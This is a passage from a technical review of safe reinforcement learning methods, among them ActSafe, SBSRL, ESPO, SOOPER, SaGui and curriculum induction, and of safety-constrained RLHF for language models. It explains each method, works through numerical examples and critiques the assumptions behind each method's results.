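CERL, an earlier method of this kind from *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, trains several world models on camera images and applies the budget to the highest safety cost that any of them predicts. It also uses a log barrier, a term that makes the policy's score drop steeply as the predicted cost approaches the budget. But CERL does not deliberately explore to find out which other policies might be safe, so it can miss a good policy just outside the set already predicted to be safe.

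### ActSafe: exploring to find out what is safe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) adds an exploration phase. The method starts with at least one policy known to be safe. Among the policies that stay within the safety budget under every plausible model, it chooses the one expected to visit the most uncertain states, regardless of reward. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward and keeps the pessimistic safety constraint.

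In the vase example, the robot might first drive slowly along the edge of a gap to measure how much its wheels slide. A robot that only pursued reward would have no reason to do this, and might never learn that the gap is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within its safety budget in every episode and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a known safe policy, and uncertainty estimates that contain the true dynamics. The bound on the number of episodes includes the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64. Like the bounds for small problems, it poorly predicts how much training a real robot would need.

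The first ActSafe experiments used Gaussian processes to model a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe stayed within the safety limit throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average prediction exceeded the limit, as did OPAX, which explores without any safety constraint. ActSafe earned slightly less reward afterwards than either alternative.

For harder tasks, As and colleagues used neural networks and camera images. A simulated robot in Safety Gym had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, with a safety budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode and 5 million interactions in total. They compared ActSafe with CPO, LAMBDA (an earlier world-model method) and a version of SafeDreamer, which combines a world model with a Lagrangian weight. ActSafe had far fewer violations than all three, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. SafeDreamer generally did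 worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA on both reward and safety.

All the methods began with 200,000 interactions in which safety did not count, which As and colleagues compare to supervised data collection before a robot starts work. This period is only 4% of the run, but it could contain a much larger share of the unsafe steps. If the agent averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode during this period, it would add 20,000 to the 120,000 that the budget allows over the rest of the run.

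In one experiment, the safety constraint seems to have made exploration more efficient. The agent had to swing up a pole without moving its cart too far from the centre, and it received a reward only when it succeeded. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed after 1 million but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX needed more steps because it explored a larger area, most of which was irrelevant to the task. This is more evidence against premise 4, although one task isn't enough to tell how often safety constraints have this effect.

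### Sampling-Based Safe RL: a budget for every sampled model

A policy is safe under every plausible model if

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of all models consistent with the data. This set is usually infinite, so a computer can't check every member. For its larger tasks, ActSafe instead adds a penalty to the predicted safety cost wherever the models disagree. The designer has to tune the size of this penalty. If it is too large, it rules out harmless routes, and if it is too small, it lets dangerous ones through.

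Vignola and colleagues avoid this penalty in their method, SBSRL, published in May 2026. They draw $M$ sample models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and require the policy to meet a slightly tighter budget in each one:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M.$$

For the vase robot, each sample could be a version of the room with a different floor. A policy passes only if it stays within the tighter budget on both slippery and rough floors. As real data arrive, SBSRL corrects predictions that fall outside the range consistent with the data, so the sampled floors become more alike and more policies pass.

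The guarantee requires at least one sample to be close to the real environment, and the allowance $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. If each sample has probability $p$ of being close enough, the probability that none of $M$ samples is close enough is $(1-p)^M$. With $p=1\%$, it takes 299 samples to be 95% sure that at least one is close enough.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments and five neural networks in the rest. By the same formula, 95% confidence requires $p$ to be at least 9.5% with 30 samples and at least 45% with five. They say that their theorem can require a large number of samples but that far fewer were enough in practice, and that the theorem doesn't apply to the neural-network version.

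SBSRL maximises reward from the start, without a separate exploration phase. It also requires each policy to pass through states with at least a set amount of uncertainty. This rule has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, and exploration stops.

On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. Both methods used the same kind of sampling in this comparison, so the advantage probably comes from the exploration rule. On the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL also stayed within budget throughout, but a version that applied the budget only to the average prediction did not.

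On five larger simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, SBSRL stayed within budget in every training episode. It also earned more reward than the safe alternatives, which included Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER. Each task had 25 runs, from five different starting models.

The final test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact. Training began with 25,000 interactions from a slow but safe policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 actions per second. Over 75 further episodes, SBSRL improved on that policy and stayed within budget, while the version that used the average prediction had a higher safety cost. The experiment used three random seeds, so it shows that the method can work on hardware but gives only a rough idea of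 how reliably it does so.

| Test | Data from before the safety comparison | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, Safety Gym from images | 200,000 interactions, safety not counted | Far fewer than with the three other methods |
| SBSRL, five simulated tasks | Stored data, possibly from an unsafe policy | None |
| SBSRL, real race car | 25,000 interactions from a safe policy | None |

Only the race car's starting data came from a policy chosen for its safety. A full count of unsafe events in the other two tests would have to include those in their starting data.

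### When the model is wrong

The main objection to world models is that small prediction errors can add up. If a model's prediction of a robot's sideways movement is off by 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction, the predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after 50 steps, enough that a predicted near miss could be a collision in reality.

Training can also make the errors worse. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) calls this model exploitation, in which the policy moves into regions where the model has little data. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through the leg of a table, the policy will learn to take that shortcut because it looks fast and safe. As with the five routes, this happens because a search for the best prediction tends to find the most favourable errors.

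Pessimism helps only when the agent can detect that a prediction is uncertain. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) finds that existing methods assign low uncertainty to exactly the things a model has never experienced. For example, five networks trained on the same dry floor may all predict good grip on a wet one, so a method that measures uncertainty by their disagreement would not detect the danger. The paper proposes learning uncertainty from experience and letting it build up over an imagined rollout, so that the agent gives less weight to predictions far into the future. In its experiments, this led to safer choices and faster learning.

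As and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by changing the motor or the floor friction after 300,000 interactions. Without pessimism and the log barrier, the agent sometimes exceeded its budget after the change. Pessimism made the transition safer but sometimes reduced reward. The changes were limited in size, and the agent could still gather data under the new conditions. Such data would come too late if the first surprise caused serious harm.

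The guarantees for both methods assume that the real environment lies within a known distance of the initial model, and an engineer may have no way to check this in a new building.

### Computation in place of interactions

World models replace real interactions with computation. In the Gaussian process experiments, SBSRL had to simulate every candidate sequence of actions on all 30 models. The computation for a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data makes it take about eight times as long. Vignola and colleagues therefore used neural networks for the race car.

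Their simulated experiments each took less than 90 minutes, with one graphics processor per run. If a fast, accurate simulator is available, as in CRAX, a learned model may save little time. A learned model is much more useful on a real robot, where interactions are slow and collisions can cause damage.

Replay also uses extra computation, since each reuse of a stored interaction requires another network update, but it usually uses less than training and simulating several models.

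### When reward and safety pull in different directions

Adaptive sampling needs neither a replay buffer nor a world model. ESPO, the on-policy method in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, changes the number of interactions it collects before each update.

ESPO first compares the average safety cost with the budget. If the cost is well over budget, ESPO optimizes only to reduce it. If the cost is well under budget, ESPO optimizes only to raise reward. In a band around the budget, it does both and has to check whether the two aims conflict.

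A gradient is the direction of change that improves something fastest. Suppose the vase robot's policy has just two settings, speed and distance from the vases. The gradient for reward is $g_r=(3,0)$, so only more speed would help. The gradient for lower safety cost is $g_c=(-1,1)$, so the robot should slow down and keep further away. Multiplying the matching parts and adding them gives

$$g_r\cdot g_c=3\times(-1)+0\times1=-3.$$

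A negative result means that the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, here 135, which ESPO treats as a conflict. A step along their average, $(1,0.5)$, would increase speed more than distance. The dot product of this step with $g_c$ is $-0.5$, so it would make the robot less safe.

ESPO removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g_r'=(3,0)+\tfrac32(-1,1)=(1.5,1.5),\qquad g_c'=(-1,1)+\tfrac13(3,0)=(0,1).$$

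Their average is $(0.75,1.25)$. Its dot product is 2.25 with $g_r$ and 0.5 with $g_c$, so a small step in this direction improves both reward and safety. The robot speeds up a little and keeps much further from the vases.

ESPO collects more data than usual when the gradients conflict, because a small error in either one can then make an update harmful instead of helpful. It collects less when they don't conflict or when it is optimizing only one objective. For example, if the normal batch were 10,000 interactions and ESPO used 12,000 during a conflict and 7,000 otherwise, it would use fewer interactions overall as long as conflicts occurred in fewer than 60% of updates.

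The paper compares ESPO with two methods on the first three tasks below and with three others, including PPO-Lagrangian, on the last two:

| Simulated task | ESPO, interactions | Other methods, interactions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 5.7 million | 8 million | 29% |
| Walking | 6.2 million | 8 million | 23% |
| Humanoid standing up | 5.1 million | 8 million | 36% |
| Hopping within a speed limit | 7.3 million | 10 million | 27% |
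| Four-legged running within a speed limit | 7.6 million | 10 million | 24% |

The 25–29% saving given in the paper's summary matches the averages for the two groups of tasks. Training time also fell, for example from 57–67 minutes to 50 on the reaching task. ESPO generally earned more reward and kept closer to the safety limit than the other methods.

These figures compare whole training runs, not the number of interactions needed to reach the same reward. If another method had stopped improving after 6 million interactions, its last 2 million would count towards ESPO's saving even though they were unnecessary. The paper also proves that changing the batch size reduces the number of samples needed, but the theorem covers small problems with finitely many states and doesn't quantify the reduction.

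Part of ESPO's advantage may come from how it combines the aims of reward and safety. CRPO, one of the methods it was tested against, optimizes only for safety whenever the policy exceeds the safety limit, and can move back and forth across that limit. In one comparison, 99.4% of ESPO's updates optimized at least partly for reward, compared with 35.6% of CRPO's.

The benefit should also depend on how often reward and safety conflict. In COX-Q's navigation tasks, they conflicted in less than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in less than 2% on a task with a box to push. The rate may differ for ESPO, which compares changes to the whole policy, while COX-Q compares changes to individual actions. But if conflicts are equally rare for ESPO, it would nearly always use the smaller batch. That could make learning worse on these tasks, where the agents already had too few examples of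 danger to estimate safety cost well.

Neither CRAX nor the COX-Q experiments include ESPO, so ESPO's saving of about a quarter is relative to other on-policy methods from 2024 or earlier. A comparison with SAC-Lagrangian or CAL would be a harder test.

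## Starting from offline data, simulators or a safe policy

Replay, world models and adaptive batches reduce the number of interactions an agent needs once it is acting in the real environment. An agent can also start with knowledge from recorded data, a simulator or a cautious policy, which leaves it fewer dangers to discover by accident. But collecting the data, building the simulator or checking that the policy is cautious can also involve interactions and accidents.

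Offline learning means training on a fixed set of recordings. In this section, a violation means an average safety cost per episode above the budget. We count crashes separately.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, uses two policies. The prior policy is cautious and comes from a simulator or from recordings. It also serves as the backup policy. The new policy starts from it and learns to earn more reward. At each step of a real episode, the new policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the robot takes it only if

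$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the sum reaches the budget $d$, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 10 and all the numbers already include discounting. The robot has used 6, and the forecast for its next action is 3.5. The total is 9.5, so it continues. The action costs 1, as predicted, which brings the amount used to 7 and leaves 2.5 of the forecast for the backup policy. The new policy now proposes a riskier action with a forecast of 3.5. The total would be 10.5, so the backup policy takes over.

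The handover works because the check one step earlier showed that the robot could take one more action and then follow the backup policy for an expected total of 9.5. The robot therefore always keeps enough of its budget to retreat. If it had used only 2, it could have taken the riskier action.

SOOPER calculates the forecast with a world model and adds a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the forecast of 3.5 consists of 2.7 for predicted contacts and a penalty of 0.8 for uncertainty. If more driving nearby reduces the penalty to 0.2, the total falls from 10.5 to 9.9, and the robot can take the action that was ruled out before.

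As with ActSafe, the designer must choose the penalty's size. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on a task where a cart swings up a pole, the agent stayed within budget more reliably with larger penalties but earned more reward with smaller ones.

### Why imagined episodes end at the handover

The new policy trains inside the world model. An imagined episode ends at the step where the backup policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there.

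Suppose the vase robot earns 30 on a fast route before the handover, and the backup policy would earn another 25, for a total of 55. A slightly wider route never triggers the handover and earns 80, so training favours it. If the imagined episode continued under the new policy instead, the fast route might appear to earn 100, although the real robot could never complete it that way. The agent would then keep choosing the fast route and being interrupted by the backup policy.

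Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. Safety cost then stayed high on the pole task and a simulated race car, whereas with the early endings it fell and the agent used the backup policy less and less.

The final reward is the backup policy's estimated reward, so the ending isn't a punishment. If the backup policy is the best option in some part of the room, that estimate will be high there, and the agent can learn to hand over control. Some earlier methods left the designer to tune this final reward.

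Ending episodes this way also removes the safety constraint from the training problem, so SOOPER can use an ordinary learning algorithm without adjusting a weight on safety cost. Wendl and colleagues tried a variant that kept the handover rule in real episodes but trained with CRPO, and it learned more slowly and obtained less reward.

### What the guarantee assumes

SOOPER guarantees safety in every training episode only if its prior policy meets the budget in every environment consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. Like ActSafe's guarantee, this also requires calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds.

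The dynamics and safety cost must also be smooth, so that a small change in an action has only a small effect. Collisions fit this assumption badly, because a wheel that moves a few millimetres off its path can clip a vase it would otherwise have missed. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues object to smoothness assumptions in general for this reason in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), using the example of a small steering change that separates a safe pass from a crash.

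The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise, but this seems less important in practice. Wendl and colleagues added uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within budget on every task. Calibration is harder to establish because the experiments estimate uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks, which can all make the same mistake.

A second theorem bounds the total reward the agent gives up while it learns, compared with the best safe policy. After $N$ episodes, this shortfall is at most of order

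$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N ,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. The average shortfall per episode is therefore of order $\Gamma^{7/2}/\sqrt N$, which falls to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. That holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones. ActSafe has no such bound because of its separate exploration phase. SOOPER pursues reward from the beginning and adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

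### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators whose dynamics differed from the test environment's. For example, the race car's training simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground that the test simulator included. The baseline methods started from the same prior policies, and every experiment used five random seeds.

| Source of the prior policy | Test | Result with SOOPER |
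|---|---|---|
| Simulators with different dynamics | Five simulated tasks | No violations, and at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within budget |
| 2 million recorded interactions | Navigation in Safety Gym | No violations, and more reward than every rival |
| A physics simulator | Real race car | No violations, and about twice the prior policy's reward |
| 25,000 recorded interactions with the real car | Real race car | No violations, and nearly optimal reward |

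The two race-car results come from much the same task as the SBSRL test. They are strong for training on hardware, but five runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

The table also shows how much interaction went into collecting the offline data. Two million interactions equal 2,000 Safety Gym episodes of the usual length. If each episode had exactly the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps, the data would contain 50,000 unsafe steps. The 25,000 interactions with the real car took only about ten minutes to collect, but a policy trained in a simulator drove the car, so that offline result also depended on a simulator.

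A good prior policy can also speed up learning. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its radius. Agents that learned the new task from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned much faster. Another agent started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup. It stayed within budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, apparently because its backup only stopped the robot instead of continuing towards the goal.

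### Why copying a safe policy is not enough

A simpler approach is to copy a safe policy and keep training it on the new task. Yang and colleagues tried this with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. Neither remained safe, and SAC-Lagrangian was especially hard to adapt because its old reward estimates no longer suited the task. Further training changes the copied policy, and nothing in this approach preserves its cautious behaviour.

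Their own method, SaGui, keeps the original policy unchanged as a guide and trains a separate student. The guide is trained with a reward for the distance it moves at each step, subject to a safety budget, so it learns to travel widely and safely but has no particular goal. Yang and colleagues also trained a guide to act as randomly as possible within the budget. This second guide was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and its students needed more interactions to find good policies.

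The student controls the robot at the start of each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would likely choose. The weight on this bonus is the Lagrangian weight on safety, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own behavior is unsafe and becomes more independent as its safety cost falls.

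Yang and colleagues ran each method ten times in three environments. Only SaGui and EGPO stayed within budget throughout training, and EGPO had the advantage of an expert already trained on the target task. Variations on SaGui show why both policies need time in control:

- When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn the best safe policy.
- When the student collected all the data, it eventually became safe but had violations early in training.
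- When the guide's share of control fell on a fixed schedule, the agent had violations in the two more complex environments.

Under SaGui's rule, the guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. This may be acceptable if the budget allows 25 light contacts, but not if a single contact could be fatal. SOOPER's forecast can trigger a handover before any contact.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to changing lanes on a simulated highway, with a method called SRATRL. The safety cost rises when the gap to another car falls below 1.2 seconds of driving time. Once this cost passes a threshold, a teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as the student needs less help. SRATRL also gives less weight to examples of teacher actions that the current student would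 be unlikely to take.

Each student trained for 500,000 steps. In medium traffic, the results were:

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Copy of the teacher after further training | 44.62 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained from scratch | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.3 |
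| Student trained with SRATRL | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |

Further training raised the copied teacher's reward by almost half but more than tripled its safety cost. The SRATRL student became faster than the teacher and kept safer distances. The 500,000 steps don't include the teacher's training, so the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian doesn't show that SRATRL needed fewer interactions overall.

Rescuing a student during training doesn't ensure that it will be safe alone. When Huang and colleagues kept a fixed rule for teacher intervention but removed the three main refinements, the trained student crashed in 39% of episodes in medium traffic, presumably because the teacher had dealt with the consequences of its actions during training.

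SRATRL has no formal safety guarantee. Its theorem bounds only the difference in reward between the teacher and the mixture of teacher and student, and the bound is very loose. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, and a student that gives every action at least a 1% chance, the bound is informative only if the teacher is in control for about 99.7% of the disagreement between the two policies.

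### Rescues supplied by engineers

An engineer without a safe policy for the whole task may still know how to rescue the agent from particular situations. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where a parent can fit training wheels or catch the child without being able to explain how to balance.

In their method, curriculum induction, the engineer supplies several such rescues. Each has a set of states that trigger it and a rule for where to put the agent afterwards. An automated teacher chooses which rescue to use at each stage of training, and moves to the next stage when the agent earns enough reward and needs rescuing rarely enough. To find a good sequence of rescues, the teacher tries different sequences on a series of agents and compares the agents' final performance.

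The type of rescue had a large effect on learning. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, one rescue moved the student back a single step, and another sent it back to the start. Students who always returned to the start did not explore enough to reach the goal. Those who went back one step reached it, but they stopped improving because the rescue kept undoing their mistakes. The best sequence used the one-step rescue first and the return to the start later. For the robot beside the cliff, redirecting an unsafe move and ending the attempt differed in a similar way.

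Turchetta and colleagues also trained students to land a simulated spacecraft on rugged ground. A narrow safety zone kept the craft close to the landing pad, while a wide one allowed more freedom. The results are averages over ten students:

| Rescue during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow zone only | 72.4% | 1.0 |
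| Wide zone only | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| Narrow zone, then wide | 88.4% | 1.6 |

The combined sequence reduced training failures by a factor of almost 800 with little loss of final performance. It also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network, although the teacher had developed it with other students.

However, the trained students were still unsafe, failing in 10.5% of landings without rescue. At that rate, a student would be expected to fail about as often in 15 landings as in all its training. A near-perfect training record is therefore a poor predictor of how the agent will perform without rescues.

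The teacher also has to learn, which takes extra interactions. In the grid world, it tried its sequences on 30 students before the ten in the final comparison. If all 40 trained for equally long, that is four training runs for each of the final ten. With 1,000 later students, the average would be only 1.03. The rescues also apply during the extra runs, so these need not cause many accidents.

The engineer's share of the work is harder to measure. After each rescue, the simulator moved the spacecraft to a safe position and set its speed to zero, which would be impossible with a real lander in mid-descent. A real rescue would have to work every time, and it might need a crane, a net or a second controller.

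### How many demonstrations are enough

Recordings can replace a safe policy or a set of rescues, but too few can leave an agent unable to learn. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, measured this on three simulated tasks in which an agent steers around a block or through a narrow passage using only camera images. The recordings included successful trips to the goal and deliberate collisions. The agent used them to learn a safe set, the states from which it expected to be able to complete the task, and then planned its movements to stay inside that set.

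In experiments by Quessy and colleagues, the agent earned no reward on the simplest task with fewer than 125 demonstrations. The narrow-passage task required at least 50. On the third task, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, it did not learn a reliable policy with any number of demonstrations they tried.

With too few examples, the agent often missed the goal. Every miss made it less confident that the states it had passed through were safe, which led to more misses. On the simplest task, the safe set had almost disappeared after 50 updates. The agent then stayed at its starting position, where it had no accidents but learned nothing.

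Quessy and colleagues' remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the last 25 episodes from the training data if the agent performed too badly in them. This prevents a run of failures from shrinking the safe set. The agent then needed only 25 demonstrations for the simplest task, a fifth as many as before, and learned the acceleration task from 125.

Deleting episodes is risky because they may contain collisions that the agent should learn from. Ju and colleagues instead store falls separately. Combining the two approaches might work better, by keeping collisions as examples of danger and deleting harmless failures.

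Producing the demonstrations can also take a lot of training. For the simplest task, a short hand-written program was enough. It steered towards one fixed point for the first 20 steps, towards another until step 60, and then towards the goal. To see whether an agent could manage without such a program, Quessy and colleagues trained one for 4 million steps to produce its own varied behaviour. They then selected 100 successful trips and 100 collisions from that behaviour, which works out to 20,000 training steps per demonstration.

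The self-generated demonstrations were more varied than those from the hand-written program, and after 50 further episodes they led to a larger safe set. But the agent took longer to learn to reach the goal, partly because its examples did not show it how to stop there. Quessy and colleagues suggest that this variety makes exploration safer. Their evidence is a map of what the agent had learned about the room, and their learning curves show reward, not collisions. The method still needed some human guidance, because the designers had to reward the agent for approaching the goal and penalise it for getting stuck on the block.

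### When the starting policy is wrong

All these methods rely on assumptions that must hold in the real environment. SaGui's guarantee, for instance, requires that the guide's actions lead to the same expected safety cost there as in training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may be of no use if the costs differ.

SOOPER has the same weakness. Suppose the robot has used 6 of its budget of 10, and the backup policy is forecast to use another 3.5. If the real floor is so slippery that the backup policy uses 8, the episode ends at 14. The handover rule worked as designed, but it gave control to an unsafe policy.

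Learning from this episode may not solve the problem. The new data raise the forecast, so control passes to the same faulty backup policy earlier next time. If that policy's average cost from the start of an episode is 12, an accurate forecast exceeds the budget before the robot moves. Under the rule, the robot then follows the backup policy almost all the time and has little chance to try anything safer.

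Wendl and colleagues start SOOPER from three prior policies with different levels of caution, and it stays within budget and reaches the same high reward with each. All three policies were cautious enough to be safe in the test environment, so these results show that SOOPER can recover from a prior policy that earns too little reward. Wendl and colleagues do not test whether it can recover from a dangerous one, which is a much harder problem.

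The best defence may be to make the prior policy more cautious than it needs to be in the simulator. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR, a 2025 method for safe transfer from simulation. It trains a policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties and raises the safety cost wherever their predictions of what happens next differ. A vase robot trained this way would avoid tight turns if they succeeded on some floors and failed on others. It would still be unprepared for a floor more slippery than any in the simulator.

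This approach can tolerate some simulator errors that no choice of settings would correct. The simulator used to train the race car's prior policy had no tyre forces, yet SOOPER had no violations in the more realistic version. The caution that the policy learned from one kind of uncertainty seems to have also protected it against this modelling error, at least on this task.

The lane-changing results are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues tested their finished policies among cars that followed routes recorded on an American highway. The SRATRL student crashed in 9% of episodes, up from 1–2% in the original simulator. The copied teacher crashed in 10%, so SRATRL had lost most of its advantage in avoiding crashes. Recorded cars can't brake to avoid a collision, as real drivers often would, so some of the increase may come from the test itself.

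An engineer can check a starting policy in the real environment before allowing any learning, but this also takes interactions. The number needed depends on the gap between the policy's average safety cost and the budget. Suppose the vase robot's budget is two contacts per crossing and the number of contacts has a standard deviation of two. If the policy averages half a contact, about 16 crossings are enough to place its average three standard errors below the budget. If it averages 1.9, the same confidence takes 3,600 crossings. A very cautious policy therefore takes far fewer interactions to verify, although it earns less reward at first.

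Rare accidents are harder to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a serious accident is below 1% per crossing takes 299 crossings without one, or about 1.7 hours of driving at ten steps a second. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such crossings, or nearly 17 hours. On the real race car, SBSRL learned in only 75 episodes after its initial data collection, so checking a starting policy to this standard could easily take more driving than the learning that follows.

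## Whether the argument holds for language models

Unlike an engineer testing a real robot, the developers of a language model can generate thousands of answers without anyone acting on them. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and an interaction is usually one generated answer and its score. In this section, a violation is a harmful answer or, for an agent that uses tools, a harmful action.

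If a model writes instructions for a crime during a closed training run, no user reads them. More interactions can still bring more violations, as premise 3 states, but these violations are mostly text that harms no one. The exception is the people who label the answers, because they have to read the harmful ones.

Premises 1 and 2 apply more directly to language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) lists a model of people's preferences about harm and a training method that uses that model as two additions that safety requires.

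### Safe RLHF step by step

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned this into a CMDP. One round of their method has five steps:

1. The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt.
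2. Annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe or unsafe. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
4. A cost model learns to predict safety cost from the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels.
5. The language model trains with a Lagrangian method, using the scores from these two models.

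The cost model gives harmful answers a positive safety cost $C$ and harmless ones a negative safety cost. Its training treats

$$\sigma(C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

as the probability that an answer is harmful. A safety cost of 0 therefore means 50%, and −3 means about 5%. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Because the limit applies to an average, a very safe answer scored −9 can offset a probably harmful one scored 3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this "safety compensation" and warns that a model can be too restrictive on some prompts while remaining unsafe on others.

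Compared with ordinary RLHF, the method adds a safety label for every answer, a second ranking and a cost model as large as the language model. Dai and colleagues selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, and researchers rechecked at least 10% of each batch of labels. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process is expensive, as is typical of RLHF.

### What three rounds achieved

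Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, partly because it gave both safe and harmful answers. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its answers to their test prompts harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. In human comparisons, the model also gained about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players.

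Helpfulness and safety improved together, contrary to premise 4. Each generated answer supplied data for both models, so safety did not need a separate set of answers. However, no model trained for three rounds on helpfulness alone, so the experiment does not show whether the safety limit reduced the gain in helpfulness.

Some of the additional work also made training more efficient. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave only one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they answered separate questions. Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on safety cost, from 0.01 to 100. None matched the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness that the Lagrangian method achieved in a single run.

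Safe RLHF also had to keep finding new examples of unsafe behavior. By the second round, the model could handle most of the original harmful prompts, so the researchers began writing new attacks to expose its remaining weaknesses. As in the Pong experiment, a safer policy produced fewer violations to learn from, but here the researchers could provoke them without damaging anything.

### Calculating the safety weight in advance

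A Lagrangian method normally finds the weight on safety while it trains the policy, and some versions retrain the language model each time the weight changes. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate the weight first and then train the model once.

Their method relies on a penalty in RLHF for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. Let $r$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $g$ a safety score that is higher for safer answers, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. For any safety weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy is

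$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy can give the same answers as the reference model, but with different probabilities. A sample of the reference model's answers is therefore enough to predict how safe the best policy would be at any weight, without training that policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a risky answer half the time and a cautious answer the other half, and $\beta=1$. The risky answer has a reward of 2 and a safety score of −1, while the cautious answer has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. With no weight on safety ($\lambda=0$), the best policy gives the risky answer about 88% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, both answers have a combined score of 1, so the policy gives each half the time and is as safe as the reference model. To raise the average safety score to 0.5, the policy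 must be cautious 75% of the time, which requires a weight of about 1.55.

For many prompts and answers, Huang and colleagues find the weight by minimising

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,h(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

Here $h$ is the answer's safety score minus the required average. The slope of $D$ at any weight equals the amount by which the best policy for that weight exceeds the safety requirement. At the minimum, the policy either meets the requirement exactly or meets it with a weight of zero. Because $D$ is convex, a standard optimiser can find this point without swinging back and forth as the Lagrangian weight can during training.

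Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The same scored answers can be used for many different safety requirements. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculated weight tended to be too high, especially for strict requirements.

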